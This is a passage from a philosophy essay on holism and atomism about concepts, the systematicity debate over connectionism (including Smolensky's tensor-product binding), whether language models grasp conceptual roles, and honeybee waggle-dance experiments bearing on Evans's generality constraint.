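Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in *Holism* (1992), examined the arguments for holism and found none that worked. One was that if some inferences are part of a word's meaning, all of them are. In Mrs T's case, the inference from "he was assassinated" to "he is dead" seems to help fix the content of ASSASSINATION. If there is no principled difference between this inference and the one to "the newspapers reported it", the argument goes, then the second also helps fix the content, and so does every other inference a person draws with the concept.

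As it stands, the argument doesn't establish holism. No principled line separates bald men from men with hair, but it doesn't follow that all men are bald. The argument would have to show that the two kinds of inference don't differ at all, even in degree. But if they don't, it is just as reasonable to conclude that *no* inference fixes content, which is close to what Fodor believed.

Fodor and Lepore also pointed out that having a belief could require having some other beliefs without requiring any particular ones, just as a card game can require other players but no one in particular. Brandom and Davidson give reasons only for thinking that a believer needs some other beliefs, which would allow two people to share a belief even if they had no others in common. The argument for holism depends on the stronger claim that a believer needs particular other beliefs.

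Atomists, who deny that any inferences fix content, can still agree that every assassinated person is necessarily dead, but they regard this as a fact about assassinations and not about the concept. Their test for having a concept can be very undemanding. *Concepts, Belief, and Perception* (Byrne 2021) draws from Fodor an account on which someone has the concept DOG if she believes anything about dogs as such, even that they are Martian robots. This test doesn't settle whether Mrs T had the concept of assassination, because it is disputed whether she believed anything about assassination. Atomism is hardest to defend for concepts like AND, because nothing in the world could trigger AND in the way that dogs can trigger a symbol for dogs. It is hard to see what could make a symbol mean *and* except the inferences people draw with it.

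Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), uses such cases to argue that there is a principled line. On his account, a thinker has AND if she finds it compelling, without further reason, to move from *P* and *Q*, taken separately, to "*P* and *Q*", and from "*P* and *Q*" to each of them. She needs no beliefs about the weather or the Senate. If someone could write a similar list of inferences for ASSASSINATION, it would presumably include the step to "dead" and leave out the length of a president's term, which would agree with most people's verdict on Mrs T.

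Such lists are difficult to write, and they would have to allow for experts who disagree. Timothy Williamson presses this objection with the example of the logician Vann McGee, who argued in 1985 that modus ponens has exceptions. Modus ponens is the rule that takes us from "if *P* then *Q*" and *P* to *Q*. McGee may be wrong, but nobody thinks he fails to understand "if". A molecularist could say that McGee is still inclined to make the inference, even though he rejects it on reflection. That is probably true, but it makes the requirement much weaker than it first seemed.

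### Whether two people can share a concept

Even one disagreement is a problem for holists. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 999 points about credit but differ on one. Ann thinks an unpaid phone bill can lower a credit score, and Ben doesn't. If every belief about credit helps determine the concept's content, they have different concepts, and when Ann says credit is cheap and Ben says it isn't, they aren't contradicting each other. Ann can't change her mind about phone bills either, because she would then have a new concept and be thinking about something else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers treat this as a refutation of Davidson's view. Davidson denies that his holism goes so far. He says that concepts need a framework of other concepts, but that this doesn't stop two people from sharing a concept in any sense that communication requires.

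Other holists reply that Ann and Ben have *similar* concepts, and that similarity is enough. Stich gives roughly this reply in the chapter after the one about Mrs T. When we say that someone believes that McKinley was assassinated, we mean that she is in a state like the one we would express in those words, and the context determines which similarities matter. This would explain the mixed answers about the future scientists. It also fits what people say about Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. If someone tells her and a sighted person that there is a cat in the next room, we would ordinarily say that they come to believe the same thing, even though a cat could lead each of them to that belief in very different ways.

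Fodor and Lepore objected that this kind of similarity depends on sameness. If Ann's and Ben's concepts are similar because they share 999 beliefs, then those beliefs must have the same content, which strict holism doesn't allow. Work on neural networks suggests a way round this. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000), trained networks of different sizes to classify colours, and compared only the distances between each network's internal responses. Suppose that in one network the distance from CREDIT to DEBT is 2, from CREDIT to GIFT is 5, and from DEBT to GIFT is 6, and that in another network each distance is twice as large. The two arrangements have the same shape, even if no single unit in one network corresponds to any unit in the other. Laakso and Cottrell found that networks which had learned the same task arranged the colours in very similar ways.

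So holists can measure similarity without first finding a belief that two systems share. But they still need a way to pair the responses of one network with those of the other. Laakso and Cottrell paired them by giving both networks the same colours, and an atomist will notice that this relies on what causes each response.

### Arthritis in the thigh

In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge describes a man who has had arthritis for years. He knows that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the idea and asks what else could be wrong with his thigh.

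Burge says that the man had beliefs about arthritis all along, and that one of them was false. He then imagines the same man, with the same physical history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for some ailments of the thigh. There the man would not have our concept, and his fear could be true. If Burge is right, which concept a person has depends partly on how other people use the word. Stich adapts the idea by supposing that the British call "chicory" what Americans call "endive", and vice versa, and that an American and an Englishman both know only that "chicory" is bitter. Both men link the word to the same few ideas, but it refers to a different vegetable for each of them, so a concept's links to other ideas don't fully determine what it is about.

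Burge's patient is a problem for any molecularist who thinks that having ARTHRITIS requires accepting that it is a disease of the joints. But the case doesn't show that someone can have a concept without any related concepts, because the patient has DISEASE, PAIN and JOINT, and knows how to use them. Burge also limits how badly someone can misunderstand a concept and still have it. If a man thinks that an orangutan is a fruit drink, we would hesitate to say he believes that he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast.

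Mrs T falls somewhere between the patient and the man with the fruit drink. She had learned "assassinated" from the same community as everyone else, and she would presumably have accepted a reminder of what it meant. If deferring to other people were enough, she would still have had the concept. The common verdict on her suggests that deference can make up for a gap or a mistake in someone's understanding, but not for an almost complete lack of it.

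### Does CREDIT need MONEY?

Cappelen and Dever ask whether understanding "credit" involves understanding money, borrowing and history, and DEBT seems worth adding to their list. An atomist will say that CREDIT requires none of these, only a symbol with the right connection to credit. But credit can't be seen or smelled, so it is hard to imagine what could connect a mind to it except knowledge of what people owe one another, or dealings with people who have that knowledge.

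A molecularist has to take the candidates one at a time. MONEY seems dispensable, since a farmer who lets a neighbour have a sack of grain until the harvest has given him credit, and both could understand this in a village without money. BORROWING seems dispensable too, since a customer with a tab at a bar has credit but hasn't borrowed anything. DEBT is harder to do without, because someone who had no idea that the farmer's neighbour *owed* anything couldn't distinguish credit from a gift. Even an anthropologist who thinks that all gifts are a form of credit would say so because she thinks they create debts. So DEBT is the best candidate for a concept that CREDIT requires, and it probably requires in turn some notion of a later time when the debt falls due.

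HISTORY belongs on the list if it means some grasp of the past. Anyone who has DEBT needs that, since people owe things because of what has already happened. It does not belong if it means a person's credit history. Lenders use past payments as evidence of who will repay, but the first loan ever made had no such record behind it.

For a strict holist, CREDIT depends on all four, along with everything else the thinker believes, including trivial beliefs about particular banks. Brandom would require only that someone who says a customer deserves credit can give reasons for the claim and see what counts against it. A medieval moneylender and a modern mortgage broker could rely on quite different reasons. Burge would let a person get even DEBT partly wrong. A student might think that debts always vanish when the lender dies and still have the concept, as long as he is willing to let a lawyer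 correct him.

### Language models and conceptual roles

SmartCredit has a history connecting it to credit but may have none of the related concepts. People usually have the opposite doubt about language models, which have learned much about how words are related but may not connect those words to anything outside the text. According to conceptual role semantics, a concept's meaning comes from its role in a network of inferences. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used this idea to argue that language models can learn meanings from text. As Millière and Buckner present it, the argument relies on words like "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful although they don't clearly refer to anything in the world. Their meaning must therefore come from their relations to other concepts. Text contains plenty of evidence about those relations, because people who have the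 concepts wrote it.

If this is right, a language model could hardly have only one concept. But the holist's difficulties would be especially severe for it, because each step of training can adjust a huge number of connections at once. On a strict version of the theory, almost every word would change its meaning at every step. Millière and Buckner add that it is hard to get from a word's role to the conditions under which a sentence is true. They also note that the philosopher Ned Block, whose version of the theory Piantadosi and Hill's argument recalls, required conceptual roles to connect perception with action. This requirement is less of an obstacle for models that take in images and operate software than for models that only continue a text, though Block had in mind a creature moving around in the world.

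Millière and Buckner think the most serious difficulty is whether the statistical patterns a model learns are inferential roles at all. In English, "assassinated" often appears near both "dead" and "president", but only the first association corresponds to a valid inference, because an assassinated archbishop is dead but was never president. A model could learn to treat the two differently, and researchers could check by asking it about archbishops. Correct answers would show that it makes the valid inference, but Block's theory, as Millière and Buckner read it, requires more. A person who understands "assassinated" thinks that anyone who calls a man assassinated and denies that he is dead has made a mistake. A model can write that too, but this is weak evidence that it holds itself to the rule, because its training text includes many people correcting one another, and it may state a rule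 and then break it.

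## "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

On Fodor's view, an illness like Mrs T's might cause a patient to lose the concept LOVES but keep JOHN and MARY. But it should never leave a patient with all three concepts and the ability to combine them in only one order.

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn used the systematicity of thought to argue against connectionism, the view that thinking consists of activity spreading through a network of simple units, much as in SmartCredit. Their argument goes roughly like this:

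1. People's thoughts come in groups. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. This happens too regularly to be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A classical architecture explains it. Such a system computes over symbols with parts, and it forms both thoughts from the same three symbols by the same rule, so if it can form one it can form the other.
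4. Units and connections alone don't explain it. A network can have a state for John's loving Mary without being able to get into any state for Mary's loving John.
5. Engineers can build a network whose states do have parts, and whose processing depends on the arrangement of those parts. But then the network is running a classical architecture.
6. So a network either leaves the regularity unexplained or explains it by implementing a classical architecture.

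Fodor and Pylyshyn were happy with the second outcome. They recommended that connectionists study how the brain runs a classical system, as an engineer might study how a chip runs a program. Both sides agree that brains consist of neurons, but they disagree about whether anyone can explain thinking without mentioning symbols.

The evidence for the first step comes mostly from language. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", and Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage where they treat noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. To get from sentences to thoughts, they assume that understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. They can't argue this way about animals, and they allow some exceptions. If an animal recognises the outline of a predator as a whole,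 without representing its parts, there is no reason to expect it to recognise the same parts in a new arrangement.

They make a parallel claim about reasoning. Someone who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store" can also infer it from "John and Mary went to the store". A network could easily have one of these abilities and lack the other. Nothing about units and connections rules out a network that draws such conclusions only from premises with an odd number of names.

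### A language with four sentences

Building a network that gets both sentences right would not answer the systematicity challenge, as Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds are systematic, and never denied that a network could behave systematically. If networks can implement classical systems, and classical systems behave systematically, then some networks can too.

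Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If *a* is John, *b* is Mary and *R* is loving, then aRb means that John loves Mary. The simplest way to handle this language is probably a lookup table with four lines, each pairing a sentence with its meaning. Like the learner who had memorised a complete phrase book, a mind using this table would give the right meaning for every sentence. But the line for bRa could be deleted without affecting the other three. If every mind in the population had all four sentences, the table would not explain why.

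Suppose instead that each mind has two names, a relation, and a rule that allows any name on either side of the relation. All four sentences then follow, as they did from the toy grammar with "John" and "the girl". Deleting a line from the table would remove only one sentence, but deleting the name *b* from this second design would remove three, leaving only the thought that John loves himself.

Goodale and Mascarenhas add that even if the minds really use a table, we would still need the symbolic description to explain why the table is complete. This seems only partly right. The symbolic description would show us the pattern, but if no mind in the population used symbols, something else must have filled in all four lines. It could have been evolution or a teacher who knew the rule.

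Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, discusses the evolutionary version by imagining an insect-like creature that can think only four things: that warm food is near, that cold food is near, that warm water is near, and that cold water is near. It might have a separate innate unit for each. Nothing about networks explains why every such creature has all four units, but natural selection might, if each thought helps the creature survive. Some of Fodor and Pylyshyn's critics concluded that evolution could explain human systematicity too. Lormand disagrees, because people have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from person to person and can't all be innate. Natural selection can't have supplied a unit for the thought that Lucie's score is 550, for example. It could have supplied some general way of forming thoughts, but we would still need to explain what that is.

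The table is a fair model of a network that has one unit for each thought. As Phillips points out in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, a unit affects the rest of the network only through its activity, not through the label researchers give it. The labels are misleading because they make the unit for "John loves Mary" seem to have a lot in common with the unit for "Mary loves John".

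Most connectionists instead had in mind "distributed" representations, in which a pattern of activity across many units stands for a thing. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this made no difference, and according to Lormand they defended the claim in a single sentence of a footnote. They argued that if each unit is replaced with a cluster of units, having one cluster still doesn't ensure having another. Lormand objects that the patterns may share their units. If the same hundred units carry both thoughts, as two different patterns of activity, then a network equipped for the first already has all the hardware for the second. The remaining task, which he calls a programming problem, is to ensure that a network that can produce one pattern can also produce the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn gave no reason to think that connectionists couldn't solve it.

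Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that classical architecture was the only known mechanism that could produce systematicity throughout a mind. That may have been true in 1988, but the argument rests on the lack of known alternatives. Antony (1991), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, regards the inference from "classical systems explain this best" to "the mind is classical" as invalid, though he agrees that connectionists need to explain systematicity.

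### Names, roles and multiplication

The best-known attempt to supply one is Smolensky's (1990) *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The method uses only multiplication and addition, and a network with two units for names is enough to show how it works. In this network, John is the pattern (1, 0), with the first unit on and the second off, and Mary is (0, 1).

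Adding the patterns for John and Mary is the obvious way to represent both at once, but it loses the information about who loves whom. The sum is (1, 1) in either order, so it records only who is involved. This is the problem of binding, which here means matching each name to its role.

Smolensky gives the roles patterns of their own. Here the lover is (1, 0) and the loved is (0, 1). To bind a name to a role, the network multiplies each number in the name by each number in the role. The four products fill a two-by-two grid. Mathematicians call this grid the tensor product of the two patterns. The network then adds up the grids for the whole sentence. In the table, a slash separates the top row of each grid from the bottom row.

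| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| Names added | (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) | (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1) |
| Name × lover | John: [1 0 / 0 0] | Mary: [0 0 / 1 0] |
| Name × loved | Mary: [0 0 / 0 1] | John: [0 1 / 0 0] |
| Grids added | [1 0 / 0 1] | [0 1 / 1 0] |

The final grids differ, so four units are enough to distinguish the sentences. The network can also recover the lover by multiplying the two numbers in each row of the grid by the corresponding numbers in the lover pattern and adding the results. For "John loves Mary", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), which is the pattern for John. The same steps applied to the other grid give (0, 1), which is the pattern for Mary. Using the loved pattern instead recovers the other name.

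Recovery is not exact when the role patterns overlap. Suppose the loved role is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The grid for "John loves Mary" becomes [1 0 / 0.6 0.8], and multiplying it by the lover role, (1, 0), now gives (1, 0.6), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary. Smolensky shows that the network can remove the Mary component by multiplying by a different pattern, in this case (1, −0.75). The top row then gives 1 and the bottom row gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the result is John. He proves that such a pattern exists for every role as long as no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others.

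With the simple patterns in the table, each of the four units in the grid stands for one person in one role. The top left unit, for example, is on when John is the lover. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already considered and dismissed features like "John-agent" and "Mary-patient". Their first objection was that "John-agent", as a single unanalysed feature, is no more related to "John-patient" than to "has a handle", so a mind could have one without the other. Smolensky can answer this because his scheme produces both by multiplying the same John pattern by a role. Once a network has a pattern for a new person, Bill, it can represent him as the lover or the loved without further learning.

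Their second complaint is harder to answer. If someone believes that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally, a bare set of features doesn't record whether John loves Mary or Sally. Adding whole sentences on the grid causes a similar problem. "John loves Mary" plus "Mary loves John" gives [1 1 / 1 1], but so does "John loves John", [1 1 / 0 0], plus "Mary loves Mary", [0 0 / 1 1]. This state could therefore represent either two people in love with each other or two people in love with themselves. Choosing better patterns for the names and roles wouldn't help, because each pair of sentences contains the same four bindings. Smolensky makes the same observation about strings of letters. One remedy is to multiply again, so that each whole sentence fills a further role, such as "first belief" or "second belief". This keeps the beliefs separate, but it takes eight units instead of four, and the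 number keeps doubling if we put sentences inside other sentences.

### Whether the parts are there

Fodor replied to Smolensky in a 1990 paper with Brian McLaughlin. Classical symbols literally contain their parts, so nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". Fodor and McLaughlin made this a requirement, counting one expression as a classical part of another only if the first is present whenever the second is. They argued that Smolensky's grids don't meet this requirement, and that a part which isn't present can't cause anything. If the name "John" isn't present in the network, no process in the network can respond to it.

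The grids in the table are too simple to show this fully, because their top left unit is on whenever John is the lover. Suppose instead that John is (1, 1) and Mary is (1, −1), and that the lover is (1, 1) and the loved is (1, −1). John times lover is then [1 1 / 1 1], and Mary times loved is [1 −1 / −1 1]. All four units are active in each. Their sum, the grid for "John loves Mary", is [2 0 / 0 2]. Two units are at zero, although each part of the sentence would have activated them on its own. No group of units in this state can be picked out as John's contribution.

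You also can't tell from the state alone what its parts are. In the first coding scheme, "John loves Mary" was [1 0 / 0 1], the same pattern at half the strength. So two schemes can use quite different patterns for John and Mary and still produce the same kind of activity.

One answer is to look at how the rest of the network uses the state. If it finds the lover by multiplying by (1, 1), it gets (2, 2), which is John's pattern at double strength. The grid for "Mary loves John" is [2 0 / 0 −2], and the same operation on it gives (2, −2), which is Mary's pattern at double strength. So later processing can depend on who the lover is, even though no unit is reserved for that information. This also settles which scheme the network is using, since a network that found the lover by multiplying by (1, 0) would be using a different one. Fodor and McLaughlin could say that only the activity of the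 four units has any effect, and that John's name has none. But in an ordinary computer the voltages do all the causing, and Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't think this prevented its symbols from having effects.

Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, gives a more general answer. He thinks Fodor and McLaughlin treat it as obvious, without argument, that only parts which are literally present can guide a process. This might be true, but it is an empirical claim that nobody had established. David Chalmers had already reported what he took to be a counterexample, a network that turned coded sentences from active into passive without first unpacking them into words. Aydede leaves open whether such networks succeed. His main point is that their success wouldn't free connectionists from the dilemma. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition, a system is classical if its complex representations have parts that fix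 their content and its processes are sensitive to how those parts fit together. A network that met both conditions with tensor products would have a language of thought, though an unfamiliar kind.

Lormand reaches a similar verdict by a different argument. He discusses Tim van Gelder, who argued that networks can explain systematicity with representations that don't literally contain their parts, as long as reliable processes can recover the parts. Lormand compares these representations to abbreviations. A clerk can save space by replacing each long sentence in his files with a short code, but to reason from a code he must first expand it into a sentence. Lormand thinks that a network, likewise, can use its belief about the coffee and the white sugar to plan breakfast only if it regenerates separate symbols for the coffee and the sugar and keeps them tied together while it plans. It then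 has a structured representation in the classical sense, one that literally contains its parts. Chalmers's network seems to be a counterexample because it worked on the codes directly, but it only turned sentences into the passive, which is a much simpler task than planning breakfast.

Smolensky would not have accepted that he was merely implementing a classical system. He thought a network that did only that would be faster and more robust than existing symbolic programs but just as brittle. In the networks he wanted, many soft constraints would act on the whole grid at once, and no rules would be applied to symbols step by step. Symbolic descriptions would help us understand such a network but would not be exactly true of it. If he was right, the network would have structure and would not fit comfortably on either side of the dilemma.

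By 1994 connectionists had produced many models in answer to the challenge. According to *On being systematically connectionist* (Niklasson and van Gelder, 1994), it was generally unclear whether any of them met it, partly because the two sides didn't agree on what "classical" meant. When a model works, a classicist who defines the word broadly can claim it as an implementation, and one who defines it narrowly can say that the model has no real parts. A fair test would have to fix one definition beforehand.

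### Classical systems with gaps

So far I have granted the third step, that a classical architecture explains systematicity. Kenneth Aizawa denied it. A system can have symbols and a rule for combining them without being able to form every combination, because the rule may exclude some. A programmer could write a rule that puts "John" only before "loves" and "Mary" only after it. The system would still compute over symbols with parts, but it could represent that John loves Mary and not that Mary loves John.

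Aizawa used the history of astronomy to illustrate what he was asking for. Seen from the Earth, Mercury always appears near the Sun. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, could reproduce this only by adding an assumption that linked Mercury's motion to the Sun's. Copernicus's system needs no such assumption, because Mercury's orbit lies inside the Earth's and so Mercury can't appear far from the Sun. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that connectionists have to add systematicity by hand, as Ptolemy added the link. Aizawa thought classicists do the same when they assume that the mind's grammar has no awkward restrictions. He concluded that neither side had explained systematicity by the standard Fodor and Pylyshyn set.

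The usual reply is that classical systems are systematic *by default*. Goodale and Mascarenhas consider a relation with three places, as in "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". With three names and no restrictions, it yields 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 formulas. Splitting the names into two groups, with only Ann allowed in the first place and only Bill or Claire in the others, would leave 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. But the restricted rule is longer, and anyone who proposed it as a theory of the mind would have to justify the extra length. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued similarly that a classical theorist has to go out of their way to describe a mind with gaps, whereas one would expect gaps in a network.

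This argument is more convincing for larger minds. For the four-sentence language, even Goodale and Mascarenhas think a list may be the most efficient design. With 100 names and 50 verbs, a list of every sentence would need 50 × 100 × 100 = 500,000 entries, while the alternative needs only 150 words and a rule. So simplicity favours the rule very strongly for a mind like ours and hardly at all for the four-thought insect. Simplicity also doesn't settle what evolution or training will produce, since neither always arrives at the shortest description. And a connectionist could make the same reply, because a network that multiplies names by roles is also systematic by default: it can bind any name to any role unless someone adds wiring to prevent it.

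Steven Phillips and William Wilson wanted systematicity to be more than a default. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, in 2014 they used category theory to pick out exactly those symbolic systems that *must* be systematic. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that characterises things by the maps between them. One of its basic constructions, the product, illustrates the idea. A product of the set {John, Mary} with itself is a collection of items with two maps, one giving the first name in each item and the other giving the second. For any choice of first and second name, exactly one item must have them in that order.

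A collection without bRa fails the condition because no item has Mary first and John second. A collection with two copies of aRb also fails because two items have the same names in the same order. Only a collection of exactly four items meets the condition. So if a mind forms its thoughts about love by constructing a product, it can't have three of them and lack the fourth. This rules out the restricted grammars without relying on the claim that they are contrived.

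This repairs the logic of the third step, but Aizawa could now ask why minds should construct products rather than collections with a piece missing, and the mathematics doesn't explain why. The condition also doesn't separate symbols from tables, since a complete four-line table counts as a product if the system can read off the first and second names. Phillips and Wilson have stated precisely what a mind without gaps would be like. To explain why human minds are like that, we would still have to show that brains work by such constructions, and how they came to do so.

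### How systematic people are

All of this assumes that people are systematic. That is hard to doubt in the case of John and Mary, but Fodor and Pylyshyn needed systematicity to hold across all thought, and some of the evidence for that is less clear.

English speakers say "It is likely that John will win" and "It is probable that John will win." They also say "John is likely to win," but not "John is probable to win." So knowing how to use a word in one construction doesn't always bring the ability to use it in another. This gap is only in the language, since English speakers can easily think what the missing sentence would have meant. But it does weaken an argument that infers the systematicity of thought from the systematicity of language.

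It is also unclear which combinations count as thoughts. If someone can think that John loves coffee, should they also be able to think that coffee loves John? Perhaps they can, since they can imagine it in a fairy tale. "Tuesday loves the square root of two" is more doubtful. If such combinations are not real thoughts, the mind's grammar must sort concepts into kinds and restrict where each kind can go. Goodale and Mascarenhas describe this sort of restriction as contrived, but it wouldn't be surprising to find a rule that only creatures with feelings can do the loving. If the combinations are real thoughts, it is odd that nobody can say what it would mean for them to be true.

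The claim about reasoning is the easiest to challenge. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. They choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Few people give the right answer, which is the vowel and the odd number. But if the cards show people's drinks and ages, and the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be of legal drinking age, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage customer. The two rules seem to have the same logical form, so people who reasoned by form alone should do equally well on both.

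Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that the two rules differ in form, since the first is about what the cards are like and the second is about what drinkers ought to do. Or they could attribute the failures to limits of attention and memory, as they did for sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which hardly anyone can follow at first hearing. That explanation is reasonable for such sentences, because people do better with a pencil and more time. But if every failure is attributed to limits on performance, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the claim.

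Another worry is how we test people. To find out whether someone can think that Mary loves John, we usually say "Mary loves John" and see whether they understand, so the test gives them a sentence with its parts already in order. Perhaps people's thoughts are so systematic partly because they have learned a systematic language and use it to think. If so, the regularity would be real, but it might be better evidence about English than about the brain. This objection, which Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated, is why their bet about animals matters so much to the argument.

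### Minds that never turn up

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires that a mind could think that John loves Mary without being able to think that Mary loves John, though they seem to deny this when they write that "punctate minds can't happen". If systematicity were part of what we mean by "thought", as philosophers influenced by Evans have held, a classical architecture would have no regularity to explain, just as we need no theory of why bachelors are unmarried. Lormand quotes Fodor conceding that his argument takes systematicity to be "at least sometimes a contingent feature of thought".

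Lormand thinks Fodor conceded more than he had to. If we refuse to call a state a thought unless its owner can also have the related thoughts, Lormand calls the lone state a "pseudothought". It is exactly like the thought that John loves Mary, except that its owner can't think that Mary loves John. The definition changes only what we call such a state, so we still have to explain why we regularly meet people who think and never meet anyone who merely pseudothinks.

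Aizawa's restricted grammar has two names and a relation, but only John can come first and only Mary second. It therefore produces just one sentence, "John loves Mary", which is built from three parts by a rule. Unlike the grammar that could produce only "John loves John", it leaves some combinations unused. Its structure is fully classical by Fodor's standard, but it can't recombine its parts. If a thought required only structure, a mind with this grammar would have a single thought. Anyone who denies that it would have this thought has to explain what its symbol for Mary lacks, and the obvious candidate is the ability to fill any other role.

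The argument is much stronger for people. A person who can think that John loves Mary can usually think the same about thousands of other couples, including couples she has only just heard of. It is very hard to see how she could do this unless her thoughts shared parts in some sense, either as symbols that are literally present or as patterns that a brain can combine by multiplication and later recover. Her ability is weaker evidence about which kind of parts they are, because tensor products would explain it about as well as sentences in the head would. We also can't extend the argument to other kinds of mind without further evidence.

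## Honeybees that represent where food is

Fodor and Pylyshyn made an empirical conjecture about how animals think. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans instead set a condition that every thinker must meet, the Generality Constraint. Anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must have the means to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they have a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for every object *b* they can think about. If Ann can think that the kettle is hot, and can also think about soup and about things being empty, then she can think that the kettle is empty and that the soup is hot.

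Evans held this because he thought Ann uses two abilities at once when she thinks that the kettle is hot. One is the ability to think about the kettle, which she uses again when she thinks that it needs cleaning. The other is her grasp of what it is for something to be hot, which she uses again when she thinks about the soup. If neither ability ever worked outside this one thought, we would have no reason to say that she had two abilities rather than one, or that her thought had any parts. Evans put the point in terms of abilities because he didn't want to assume that people think in inner symbols.

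Systematicity is a regularity in minds, so an animal with gaps in its thinking would be an exception to it, but not to Evans's generality constraint, because if Evans is right, such an animal doesn't have the concepts. According to *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Evans meant the principle to constrain theories of human thought, and later philosophers turned it into a test of whether a creature has concepts. Honeybees are a good subject for that test because biologists know a lot about what bees represent.

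### What a dance conveys

A forager that has found good food returns to the hive and runs in a figure of eight on the vertical comb, waggling along the middle stretch. The angle between this waggle run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun. According to *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance*, the longer the run lasts, the further away the food is. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Invertebrate Minds*, gives the example of a run tilted 30° to the right at midday. In the northern hemisphere the sun is then in the south, so the food lies 30° west of south.

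The sun's compass direction can change by more than 40° in an hour, so a bee that remembered only the angle to the sun would soon fly the wrong way. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, explain that recruits (the bees that follow a dance and then fly out) convert the angle into a compass bearing using an internal clock and what they have learned about the sun's path.

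A recruit can learn something false from a dance. Harald Esch and his colleagues trained foragers to visit a feeder beyond the end of an eight-metre tunnel. Bees judge distance by how much scenery goes past, and the walls of a narrow tunnel go past very quickly. Scientific American reported that the recruits took off in the right direction but overshot. The biologist James Gould had earlier misled recruits about direction. He painted over the small simple eyes on top of the dancers' heads, which made the dancers ignore a lamp in the hive. The recruits treated the lamp as the sun, misread the angle of the dance, and turned up at places no dancer had visited.

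Gould's result convinced most biologists that recruits don't find food by smell alone. But bees don't always depend on dances. *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees* reports that dances did the most to lead bees to new patches of flowers, but touching antennae accounted for over twice as many return visits to familiar feeders as dances did.

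The recruit's state therefore carries information about a place, guides her flight, and can be wrong. On the function-based theories, that is enough for it to represent something. Evans would also ask whether she can use it in other ways.

### Food on a lake

Gould thought that a bee could check a dance against her memory of the terrain. As Carruthers describes the test, experimenters trained one group of foragers to visit a feeder on a boat far out on a lake, and another to visit a feeder on the shore, equally far from the hive. Both feeders held a weak sugar solution. When the experimenters made both solutions much sweeter, both groups danced on their return to the hive. Many recruits flew to the shore, but none flew out over the water. More recruits came to the boat as the experimenters moved it closer to the far shore. Carruthers concludes that the bees weren't just reluctant to cross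 water, and suggests that they may have rejected the dances because food in the middle of a lake didn't fit their map.

He adds that Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues later got the same result by chance, while studying how bees measure distance. *Honeybee Odometry* describes the site, beside Lake Burley Griffin in Canberra. About 20 marked bees learned a 580-metre route, with 190 metres over land, 240 metres over water and 150 metres across an island. These bees readily flew to a feeder on a boat, but their dances lengthened more slowly with distance over water than over land, presumably because they passed less scenery over water. Recruits that trusted such a dance would search too close to the hive, so few might reach a boat even if none had rejected the dance.

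Carruthers wrote before Wray, Klein and colleagues (2008) published *Honeybees do not reject dances for 'implausible' locations*, which failed to confirm Gould's finding. Their result removes the best-known evidence that bees judge whether a dance is plausible. It doesn't prove that bees have no map, because a bee might know that a place is in a lake and go there anyway.

### Recruits released in the wrong place

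Later experiments tracked individual bees by radar. In one, by Wang and colleagues, dancers advertised an unscented feeder 384 metres from the hive, 60° east of north. The team tested 369 recruits, none of which had ever found food at the feeder's location. They caught each recruit as it left the hive, glued a transponder to it, and released it either at the hive or at one of five other sites.

The arithmetic below uses an invented release point, 600 metres due east of the hive, to show what the experiment could reveal.

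| | Metres east | Metres north |
|---|---|---|
| Food, measured from the hive | 333 | 192 |
| Release point, measured from the hive | 600 | 0 |
| Where the danced flight ends, measured from the hive | 600 + 333 = 933 | 192 |
| Course from the release point to the real food | 333 − 600 = −267 | 192 − 0 = 192 |

If the dance gives a recruit only a flying instruction, she should follow it from wherever she is and then search around the spot where it ends. If she also knows where the food is, she should at some point head north-west, towards a place she has never been.

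Most of the real recruits first flew roughly as the dance indicated and then searched in loops. During the search, more than half the bees from each of the five sites made at least one strong run towards the real food, compared with 82 per cent of those released at the hive. The team also released recruits that didn't know the terrain because they came from a distant hive. None of those released at one site made such a run, but 38 per cent of those released at another did, so a bee can apparently make one by luck.

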